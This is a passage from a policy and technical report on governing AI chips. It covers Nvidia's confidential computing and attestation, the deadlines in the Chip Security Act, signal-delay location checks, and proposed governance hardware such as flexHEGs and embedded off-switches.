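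Nvidia later extended the feature to servers with eight linked H100s or H200s. The announcement is undated, but the supported software includes Ubuntu 25.04, which was released in April 2025. Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to make this version faster. Blackwell can encrypt the links, also for up to eight GPUs.

Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026), Blackwell racks couldn't offer this because their Nvidia CPU, Grace, couldn't handle encrypted work, although the Blackwell GPU could. Rubin's CPU, Vera, can handle it.

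| Hardware | What the feature protects | Announced | When customers could use it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | One emulated GPU | October 2018 | Never sold | 17–33% (estimate) |
| A100 | Data on one GPU, but not code | Not clear | Private preview only | Not public |
| H100 | One GPU | March 2022 | Preview July 2023, general use April 2024 | Small if the GPU computes a lot on little data |
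| H100 and H200 | Eight GPUs, links unencrypted | About April 2025 | About April 2025 | Not public |
| Blackwell | Eight GPUs, links encrypted | March 2024 | By June 2026 at the latest | 1–3% for well-tuned use of models, 10–13% for training |
| Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs | January 2026 | Hardware from August to October 2026 | "Near-native", according to Nvidia |

The Blackwell figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) by Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai. They ran the same work on the same eight GPUs with confidential computing on and off. Computation was no slower with it on, because the GPU works on decrypted data, but encrypting what goes in and out added time. Each command from the CPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, so a test program that sent 181 small commands per step took 2.4 times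 as long. Bundling those commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Customers who use standard software without such tuning may lose 30–40% of performance. Training loses more performance than running a model because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance on the newer B300, but only two of the fourteen throughput results in its table reach that level. The average loss is about 4%, which is still small and far below what Volos and colleagues expected.

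### Engineering, product cycles and weak demand

The H100 went on sale four years after the Graviton paper. Confidential computing reached general use on one GPU after five and a half years and extended to eight GPUs after six and a half. The first Rubin racks came after almost eight years. This work spanned four Nvidia generations: Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell and Rubin.

Even this doesn't cover a large training cluster, which has thousands of GPUs in many racks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently. No customer seems to have published results from a Rubin rack in confidential mode. If the software takes as long as the H100's did, general use will start in early 2028, though Nvidia now has much more experience and may finish sooner.

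Nvidia was not necessarily slow in the first four years. The A100 came out in May 2020. If its development schedule was like Rubin's, Nvidia stopped adding functions to its design around April 2018, six months before Volos and colleagues published, and Hopper was the first architecture that could have included their idea. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed protecting GPUs with software alone because hardware changes have "a long lead time" before customers can use them.

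Nvidia's engineers asked for the H100's new circuits late in that chip's hardware development, and the other teams found a way to fit them in. This suggests that a small addition can still be made less than 12 months before tape-out, the central guess for the cutoff, at least if the company itself wants the function. That slightly improves the odds of getting a counter into Feynman.

The next 18 months went into software, and this too was mostly engineering. Nvidia listed better performance and a more secure driver as the changes since the preview. The work also depended on other companies, because the feature needs a CPU that has its own protected area. The oldest Intel CPUs on Nvidia's list are Emerald Rapids, which Intel launched in December 2023, more than a year after the first H100s shipped. Owners of servers with older Intel CPUs couldn't use the feature, even though their GPUs had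 the right circuits. Some AMD CPUs from 2021 did work.

Weak demand is a better explanation for the gap between Blackwell and Rubin. Intel and AMD were already selling CPUs with protected areas, so Nvidia could presumably have added one to its Grace CPU if enough customers had insisted. Blackwell racks would then have had the necessary hardware by January 2025, about 20 months before Rubin. Nvidia also left the H100's links unencrypted, which suggests that its customers cared more about speed than about security.

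There is little direct evidence about demand. Nvidia called its 2023 preview an "overwhelming success" without giving numbers. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only two cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, offered the H100 feature in production, and that none offered it on Blackwell's B100. This may be because few customers asked for it or because it was hard to set up. Nvidia also disables some of developers' usual performance measurement tools in confidential mode to prevent leaks. Companies that train the largest models in their own data centers have no outside operator to protect their data from.

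A fair guess is that weak demand accounts for two or three of the eight years, including the delay from missing CPU support and perhaps some of the software work. A law requiring the feature could have saved that time, but it could not have brought the first suitable GPU forward by much.

### How an H100 proves what it is

On an H100, attestation involves a second key and a chain of certificates. The account below draws on the work of Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the messages between an H100 and its driver, and on Nvidia's own description in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023).

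1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses. Every chip has a different one. Nvidia keeps the matching public key, destroys all other copies of the secret key, and issues a certificate for the chip.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware, and the chip stores fingerprints of the firmware and of important settings.
3. The chip mixes its fused secret with some of these fingerprints to make a second key, the attestation key, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key.
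4. The remote party sends a random number of at least 128 bits.
5. The chip answers with a report that contains the random number, 64 records with fingerprints, and data that identify the driver and firmware versions. It signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The remote party follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
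7. The remote party checks the signature and the random number. It then downloads the fingerprints that these versions should have and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the customer can send the chip secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. Nvidia says this check happens once, at startup, and doesn't slow the work afterwards.

The remote party can do the checking itself or leave it to Nvidia's online service. *EnclaveX* (2026) uses the standard terms for these roles: the chip is the attester, the verifier examines its evidence, and the relying party decides whether to trust the chip. A regulator could be the relying party and could also run its own verifier, but the expected fingerprints would still come from Nvidia. Most of the firmware is secret, so the regulator could confirm that a chip runs the code Nvidia approved but couldn't see what that code does.

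### What a regulator could reuse

A regulator could use several parts of this system on chips already in data centers. With the identity key and its certificate, it could keep a register of chips and check from time to time that each one is still there. The signed report would show whether a chip runs the required firmware version. In the eight-GPU version, the report also covers the switches that link the GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that knowing which chips are connected could help verify a developer's claims about a training run.

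But the owner has to cooperate, because whoever runs the server can turn confidential mode off, and an owner can always unplug the network cable. This doesn't matter to a bank protecting its data, because the bank won't send any to a chip that fails the check. A regulator would need a rule that requires owners to respond to checks at fixed times and treats silence as a violation.

Revoking a certificate wouldn't stop a chip either. Customers would no longer trust the chip with secrets, but it could probably still train models in normal mode, because the remote party, not the chip, checks for revocation.

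With new firmware, the chip could also include a usage counter's reading in its report and sign it with the existing key. The same key could support location checks, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes. A firmware counter could lose its total when the power goes off, but if the regulator collected the reading every day, a restart would erase at most one day's count. The regulator could also notice if a chip restarted suspiciously often.

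Confidential computing also suggests that such firmware can take longer than the three to six months Petrie expected for a licence. Nvidia already had the circuits, the keys and the source code when it shipped the H100, but still needed about nine months to offer a preview and 18 to reach general use. Its task was harder than adding a counter, because it had to encrypt almost everything that passes between the CPU and the GPU without slowing the GPU down much. For a counter that only adds one number to an existing report, 6 to 12 months seems reasonable.

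### Owners with physical access

Research published in 2025 showed that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections. Nvidia had explicitly ruled sophisticated physical attacks out of scope in its white paper two years earlier. According to Nertney, the H100 is meant to withstand basic ones, such as someone attaching a device to the connection between CPU and GPU to record the traffic. Volos and colleagues had set the same limit in 2018 by trusting everything inside the GPU's package.

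That limit makes sense for the feature's original purpose. A cloud company has little to gain from taking its own GPUs apart to spy on customers, and would lose its customers if caught. Opening the package is also difficult, and Gu and colleagues warn that it is likely to destroy the chip.

For a regulator, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to it, years to work on it and perhaps hundreds of spares. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper. An owner who copied a chip's identity key could use another device to impersonate the chip and sign false counter readings. Each chip has its own key, so the damage would be limited to that chip, but the regulator might never notice.

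Some remedies work on existing chips. Nvidia can fix firmware flaws with an update and revoke the certificate of any chip whose key it knows to be stolen. Inspectors can seal servers or watch them with cameras. But no update can replace an H100's identity key, because the key is stored in the chip's fuses. If that key leaks, nobody can reliably verify the chip's identity again.

Other remedies need new hardware, such as key storage that erases itself when tampered with, sensors in the chip, or enclosures that react to being opened. Encrypting the GPU's memory also needs new hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists unencrypted memory and links among the H100's main security problems and says Blackwell encrypts both. Nvidia fixed these problems in a new generation, so the H100s already in data centers will keep them until their owners replace the chips.

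## The Chip Security Act's deadline for checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would use location checks against chip smuggling. The secret key that Nvidia burns into every H100 could also help to show which country the chip is in. Recent versions of the bill give the Commerce Department a year to require a safeguard on exported AI chips, up from 180 days in the original. Nobody can add new circuitry to a chip within a year, so the first deadline covers only methods that already exist.

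Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Supporters argue that export limits do little good if buyers elsewhere pass the chips on to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that would be about 25,000 chips. The group argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling on this scale.

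### From 180 days to one year

The original text of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would give Commerce 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The method would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so Commerce couldn't demand something that companies still had to invent. Licence holders would also have to report credible signs that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it.

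The Act set a longer timetable for stronger functions. Commerce had one year to assess them and up to two more to require those it found appropriate. The candidates included ways to check what work a chip is doing and to change how a smuggled chip functions. Nvidia's mining limiter shows how hard it can be to detect what a chip is being used for.

By July 2025, a softer draft of the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) had doubled the first deadline to one year and listed inspections among the acceptable safeguards. It also said that the law did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check built into hardware. An amendment to the annual defense bill that August (US House of Representatives, 2025) again gave Commerce a year.

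The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, compares the committee's text with the original and points out that the assessment of stronger functions moved from one year after enactment to two. Requiring those functions could take up to two more years, so the longest possible wait for a requirement grew to about four years after enactment.

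In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the defense bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the one-year deadline and also requires a report to Congress after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270.

| Version | First requirement | Assessment of stronger functions | Requiring stronger functions | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
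| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | 1 year | Commerce must act within 2 more years | 3 years |
| March 2026, House committee | 1 year | 2 years | Commerce may act within 2 more years | 4 years |
| June 2026, defense bill amendment | 1 year | 2 years, then yearly for 3 years | Commerce may act within 2 more years | 4 years from the first assessment, 7 from the last |

The change from "must" to "may" matters more than the extra year. Under the original text, Commerce had to require any stronger function it found appropriate. The later versions only allow it to do so, so it could assess such functions every year without ever requiring one.

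The seven years in the table come from reading the June text literally. Commerce would repeat its assessment every year until five years after enactment, and each assessment seems to start a new two-year period for action.

Rehman assumes that the chip industry pressed for the longer deadlines, mainly through its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association. That is a guess, though the group did oppose the bill. Rehman also stresses that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act much sooner.

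### The defense bill of December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Senator Banks's office expected the Act to enter the Senate's version of that bill along with two other bills on chip exports (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

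Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

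The chip measures had gained momentum because of a scandal. Lawmakers had learned that Jensen Huang had an affair with a former executive of the company Megaspeed, whom US officials accuse of having links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. Huang told Congress in the week before the bill's release that he had not shared sensitive information.

Shepardson and Freifeld give no deadlines for the tracking requirement, but they cite a former White House official who says the bill contains a softened version of another chip measure, the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The tracking dates may have changed since June too, so the calendar below assumes the June text.

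### What the June dates would mean for a manufacturer

Suppose the president signs the bill on December 31, 2026, with the June dates unchanged.

| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the safeguards it plans | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a safeguard | 1 year | December 31, 2027 |
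| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger functions | 2 years | December 31, 2028 |
| Commerce's power to require functions from that assessment ends | 4 years | December 31, 2030 |

A manufacturer might not learn what Commerce planned to require until the end of July 2027, which would leave it five months to comply. It would have 95 days after the proposed rule came out. New firmware for a usage counter would probably take 6 to 12 months, and firmware that answers location checks is a similar amount of work. A company that started when the bill passed could probably finish within the year, but one that waited for the proposed rule probably could not.

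Missing the date would not necessarily stop exports, because the June text gives Commerce several safeguards to choose from:

- regular inspections or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements by a trusted company that it still has all its chips under secure control
- location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a server, using software or firmware
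- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are promises by a company and are unrelated to cryptographic attestation by a chip. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company but demand location checks from an unknown reseller in a country where smugglers are active.

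Inspections and statements need no engineering, which is one reason even a 180-day deadline was not absurd. In that time, Commerce could have required exporters to hire auditors. But an auditor can visit only a limited number of data centers, and Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections. An owner who knows the date can move chips back for the day.

The longer timetable runs to four years but still fits chip design poorly, because Commerce can spend the first two years on its assessment. If it publishes a finished specification for a new circuit in December 2028, that will be four months too late for the new architecture that Nvidia may release in 2030, based on the central guess about when designs close. The next chance would be a chip in 2031, after the deadline for requiring the function. If Commerce finished its assessment by mid-2028, the 2030 chip could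 still include the circuit.

Commerce may never require a new circuit. The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need "physical changes to hardware", or any safeguard that could hinder a chip's capability. Read literally, this means Commerce doesn't have to require these things, and a later administration might argue that it still can. A manufacturer could cite the same clause to argue that Congress intended no changes to the hardware.

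The requirement also leaves out many chips. It applies to data-center chips when a company exports them or transfers them abroad, but not to chips in the United States. A chip that a foreign company bought in 2025 and keeps would need no new safeguard. If the company sold it to another company nearby, the sale would probably count as a transfer and trigger the requirement.

### How a signal's delay shows where a chip can't be

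A location check by signal delay is possible on existing chips because it needs little more than a key that the owner can't copy and a clock in a trusted place. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended the method for AI chips in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
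2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives and checks the signature.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in that time.

This is almost the same exchange as attestation, with a clock added.

Nothing travels faster than light, and light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to travel there and back, the greatest possible distance is

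distance = speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds and no time is subtracted for signing, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers from the landmark. If the chip is known to need at least 4 milliseconds to sign, the limit falls to 600 kilometers.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't speed it up. Routing the traffic through another country, which hides a person's location from most websites, only adds to the delay. A chip in Shenzhen can therefore appear farther from Singapore than it is, but never closer. This makes the method good at ruling out locations but poor at finding a chip's exact position.

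How fast the answer must arrive depends on the distance from the landmark to the nearest place the regulator wants to rule out. The last column of the table is based on the more cautious assumption that a smuggler sends the signal through the air by radio or laser, at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond.

| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Approximate distance | Longest round trip, in fiber | Longest round trip, through air |
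|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Xinjiang | 2,200 km | 22 ms | 15 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,950 km | 19.5 ms | 13 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

In Singapore or Dubai, a landmark in the same city as the chip would leave plenty of time for delays in network equipment. In Hanoi, the chip's signing time could use up the whole allowance for delays. A regulator would then need a chip that signs very quickly, or would need to send an inspector.

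Honest owners can fail the check too, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment adds delay. Suppose a chip is 500 kilometers from the landmark, the cable between them is 900 kilometers long, and equipment adds 2 milliseconds. The round trip takes 11 milliseconds, so the check can only show that the chip is within 1,100 kilometers of the landmark. More landmarks help, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each landmark it answers.

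The H100 and later Nvidia data-center chips can already sign a random number, but perhaps not quickly enough to show where they are. A full attestation report has to pass through the driver. If that took 50 milliseconds and the landmark couldn't subtract any of that time, the landmark could only place the chip within 5,000 kilometers, which is useless in most of Asia. A short answer straight from the firmware would work better, and writing the code for it is probably most of the engineering needed on the chip. The rest of the system is outside the chip and consists of the landmarks, a register of keys and a list of where each chip should be.

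A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could put the key in a small device near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. For most smugglers, disconnecting the chips is easier. The landmark then stops receiving replies, which shows that the chips are offline but not where they went.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough recent assessment of methods for locating chips is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by its accuracy, its resistance to tampering, whether a regulator can verify the result and how easily the regulator can repeat the check.

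CSET ranked physical inspections and signal-delay checks above other electronic ways of finding a location, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. Several of the lower-ranked methods depend on the owner's honesty. The owner decides where to point a video camera and what to enter in an inventory, and can use a cheap transmitter to feed false signals to a satellite-navigation receiver.

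CSET recommends using the two best methods together, with inspectors following up suspicious results from delay checks. Delay checks are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

The analysts describe the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". They expect the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn of significant shortcomings that they think have received too little attention.

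Repairs and network faults could cause many false alarms, so a failed check can't be treated as proof of smuggling. As an illustration, if a million chips abroad were each checked once a day and one in a thousand checks failed for these reasons, BIS would have 1,000 cases to look into every day. The June text would have Commerce allow companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a safeguard before reporting a failure.

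CSET advises BIS to begin with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its own method. After a period of testing, BIS could require the best method or keep letting companies choose. This suits a one-year deadline because companies could start with inspections, which they can arrange at once, while Nvidia and others tested delay checks on real networks. But a company with something to hide would choose the method that is easiest to fool while it had the choice.

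CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to verify that it is there, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each buyer reported only on itself, nobody would notice a chip that disappeared between two sales. The June text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a central record of exported chips and their users. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify compliance with an AI treaty.

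CBO (2026), the office that calculates the cost of bills for Congress, found that the requirement would cost private companies less than a threshold in federal law of a little over $200 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, even $200 million would come to $200 per chip, a small fraction of the price. But the estimate covers a bill that companies might satisfy with audits or legal statements, so it doesn't establish what a network of landmarks would cost.

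### The dispute over feasibility

When Huizenga and the other sponsors introduced the bill, they said the technology already existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says, however, that Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking chips was feasible, reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster gave this account to MIT Technology Review in November, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

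Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of an unrecorded conversation is not strong evidence by itself. It is plausible, however, because the chips already have the key and the signing function. His account may also be compatible with the association's statement, since Nvidia's engineers could be confident about Nvidia's own chips while the association represents companies whose chips may lack the same functions. The association's best point is that the method is untested, because a method that works in principle may still produce too many false alarms on a million chips in hundreds of data centers. CSET's advice to begin with a testing period also implies that there is more to learn.

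Nvidia's public objections have been mainly about security. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches and back doors into chips, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government announced that chip in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in.

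So that investigators could find the right key, each chip sent an identifying field with the call, and the receiving chip refused to work without a valid one. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could get around this by having a computer try random fields until one passed. The field's checksum was only 16 bits long, so this took about 65,000 attempts on average. The user then had strong encryption that the government couldn't read. Customers didn't want the chip anyway, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

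The comparison only partly applies to location checks. The Clipper system depended on a store of secret keys, and anyone who stole them could have listened to private calls. A landmark needs only the public half of each chip's key, which can't be used to read data or control the chip. The later versions of the bill also disclaim kill switches and any safeguard that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

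Two of the lessons still apply. New firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and a central list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Blaze's attack is also a warning to the bill's supporters, because it defeated the control function while the rest of the chip kept working normally. A design mistake in a location check could have the same result, and designers are more likely to make one when they are rushed.

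Supporters reply that the alternative is to keep exporting chips without knowing where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argues that the US needs confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military. The bill's original text also suggests that chips with reliable safeguards could go to more countries, in larger shipments and with less paperwork. If Commerce acted on this, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to add the checks early, much as access to the Chinese market gave Nvidia a reason to hurry with the H20.

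Rehman makes the opposite criticism, that even one year is too long given how fast AI is advancing. Commerce could easily move faster on inspections, but a 180-day deadline for delay checks would have been realistic only if the manufacturer had already done much of the work.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had done some of it. In December 2025, seven months after Huizenga introduced the bill, the company presented monitoring software for data-center GPUs as an optional tool. On November 30, 2026, the software, Fleet Intelligence, became a requirement for newer cloud providers outside the United States, which are mostly young companies that rent out AI chips.

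The tool went from optional to mandatory for these customers in just under a year, without a new law or a new chip. Nvidia could move quickly because it sets its own terms of sale. It can also relax those terms whenever it likes, which it could not do with a legal requirement.

This kind of software can show that a known chip is still responding from a plausible location, but it can't account for chips whose owners never install it. The new requirement doesn't cover large cloud companies and other kinds of buyers, so Nvidia can't conclude anything when a chip that one of them bought doesn't respond. Even a provider that has to use the software can switch a server off and claim that it broke down, and someone would then have to visit the data center to check.

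A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU will pass every location check. The new BIS rule on remote access covers such rentals, but enforcing it requires knowing who the customer is.

Nvidia also has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers, because smuggled chips are chips it sold. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. Nvidia would still have to supply the firmware and the list of public keys, but it would no longer decide which missing chips to report.

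## How long governance hardware built into chips would take

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for checking what a chip is doing, whereas a location check can show only which country it is in. A small processor inside or beside the AI chip would check whether the chip's work follows a set of rules, and an enclosure would protect that processor from the chip's owner. If manufacturers started in December 2026 to build flexHEGs into new chips, those chips would probably supply 90% of the world's AI computing power by about 2033. A version added to existing servers could arrive between 2029 and 2031 but would be less secure.

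### How a flexHEG would check a chip

In *Part II* of a three-part study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) divide a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) system into a guarantee processor, which checks that the rules are followed, and a secure enclosure, which stops the owner from tampering with the processor. The system is flexible because authorized parties can load new rules later, so a government could require the hardware before deciding exactly what to check.

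Suppose a rule limits how many operations a company may use to train one model. One chip's work reveals little, because it may look like ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the purpose. In the most ambitious design, the guarantee processors therefore reconstruct the whole training run:

1. The chip, or the CPU that directs it, declares each operation: the data it reads, the calculation, and where the result goes.
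2. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results.
3. Guarantee processors on many chips combine their declarations into one record of the run.
4. Software counts the operations in the record, and a guarantee processor signs a certificate that the total is below the limit. An inspector sees the certificate but not the model.

Petrie and Aarne would like a processor fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. If it redid one operation in 192, chosen at random, it would usually miss a single false declaration, but the chance of it missing all of 1,000 false declarations would be (191/192)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.5%. Hiding a useful amount of training would take far more than 1,000. Sampling works only if the processor reads the chip's real memory, and how easily an attacker could feed it false data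 is still an open question.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it, which in a data center might take little more than seals and cameras. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts automatically. For example, its walls might contain a conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when cut, triggering charged capacitors to send a destructive voltage through the chip. Only a tamper-responsive enclosure can enforce a promise about future use, because an owner who no longer minds being caught can break a seal.

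IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell small security processors with the highest rating under the US standard for protection against tampering, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. AI chips are harder to enclose because a single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape without leaving openings for an attacker's tools. One enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip, because it needs less fitting to the hardware inside. But the more chips it holds, the more often one will fail, and every repair means opening the enclosure. Spare chips inside could let technicians leave it shut when a chip fails.

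### Four ways to add one

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes, which trade speed against security.

| Route | Time | Security | Help needed from the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | 1–4 years to change all leading designs, then only in new chips | Highest | A great deal |
| Retrofitted to existing servers | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Lower, because an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip | Some |
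| Firmware | Months for simple functions | Limited by the protections already in the chip | The manufacturer must sign the firmware |
| Software | Partly available now | Lowest | Little |

A processor on the AI chip itself has two advantages over any added part. Its signals never leave the chip, so an attacker can hardly alter them, and nobody can divert chips from the factory before they get the processor, because the same masks print both. However, the chipmaker has to do much of the work and may not want to show outsiders the result. Petrie and Aarne propose making the processor a separate block on the chip with a published design, which other governments could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips.

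Firmware is faster than new hardware because many components already contain small programmable processors. Secure boot protects the firmware, but an attacker with access to the board can sometimes defeat it by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks the signature. Repeating the check makes this harder. Several companies make the parts around an AI chip, so a government that couldn't persuade Nvidia might still persuade the maker of another component.

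A company can use software to sign a record of the code and data it loads, using keys in the CPU and GPU. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records in 2025. The record can prove how a chip trained a model, but the chip's owner can still run something else without recording it.

For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace the network card, which carries data between a server's chips and the rest of the data center. Amazon already fits network cards of its own in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The card could encrypt everything that leaves, so that only approved chips could read it. The rough cost, as a share of an H100's computing power, is

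cost = bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second)

This gives 0.5% for the 128 gigabytes per second that can leave for the wider network. The figure is about 3% for encrypting the direct links between GPUs and about 11% for encrypting all traffic to and from memory. Securing traffic at the network card therefore adds the least overhead, but it misses a lot. GPUs in the same rack exchange data over their direct links, so a job that fits in one rack never passes through the card. To detect such a job, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing that, so even a retrofit designed to avoid depending on Nvidia would probably need its help.

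### Off-switches throughout the chip

The most deeply built-in design, which Petrie proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip and has no central processor. Each block performs a simple but essential job, such as sending data left or right, and stops when its licence runs out. The licences work much like those in Petrie's 2024 firmware proposal, but each block checks its own, using a regulator's public key wired into its circuit. Each block also creates a new random number for each licence, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

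An attacker who gets past one block's check gains nothing, because using the chip would require disabling most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The main design also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The off-switch is harder to add than its small area suggests. The blocks have to sit in the chip's essential data paths, and engineers would have to check that no useful path bypasses them and that a faulty block won't stop a legitimate chip. This probably requires a new architecture. The first Nvidia architecture that could still include the off-switch would ship in 2030, based on the earlier estimates of when the company's designs close. The off-switch also creates a new danger, because all the chips would stop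 if someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's signing keys.

Besides an off-switch, a chip could have a usage counter, which measures how much work it has done. Ansari compares three ways to build one: in blocks like Petrie's, in an enclosed guarantee processor, or by adapting the H100's existing performance counters. The last option is the cheapest, and Ansari recommends it for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate. But those counters were designed to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

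### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models. They count from the day the manufacturer starts work, and add two ranges:

| | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Changing all leading chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Waiting for older chips to lose their usefulness at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
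| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

Little evidence supports the range for changing the designs. Petrie and Aarne call it rough, and their footnote supports it only with the three-year figure discussed earlier, which comes from unnamed sources.

One year is too short to build governance hardware into a chip, since Rubin took at least that long just to get from tape-out to volume shipments. The earlier calculation for a usage counter gave 21 to 45 months, with a central guess of 33.

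A guarantee processor is also a larger addition than a counter. Petrie and Aarne expect its circuit to take 10 to 40 person-years to design, so a team of 20 would need six months to two years. The central guess is that the design of the chip Nvidia may release in 2029 will close in August 2027. A team starting now might just meet that date by adapting an existing open-source design, but September 2030 is more realistic.

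Four years may be too short as an upper limit, because changing all leading designs involves not only Nvidia but also Google, Amazon and AMD, and the work isn't finished until the slowest company is done. A range of 1.75 to 4 years is reasonable for companies that cooperate from the start.

### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

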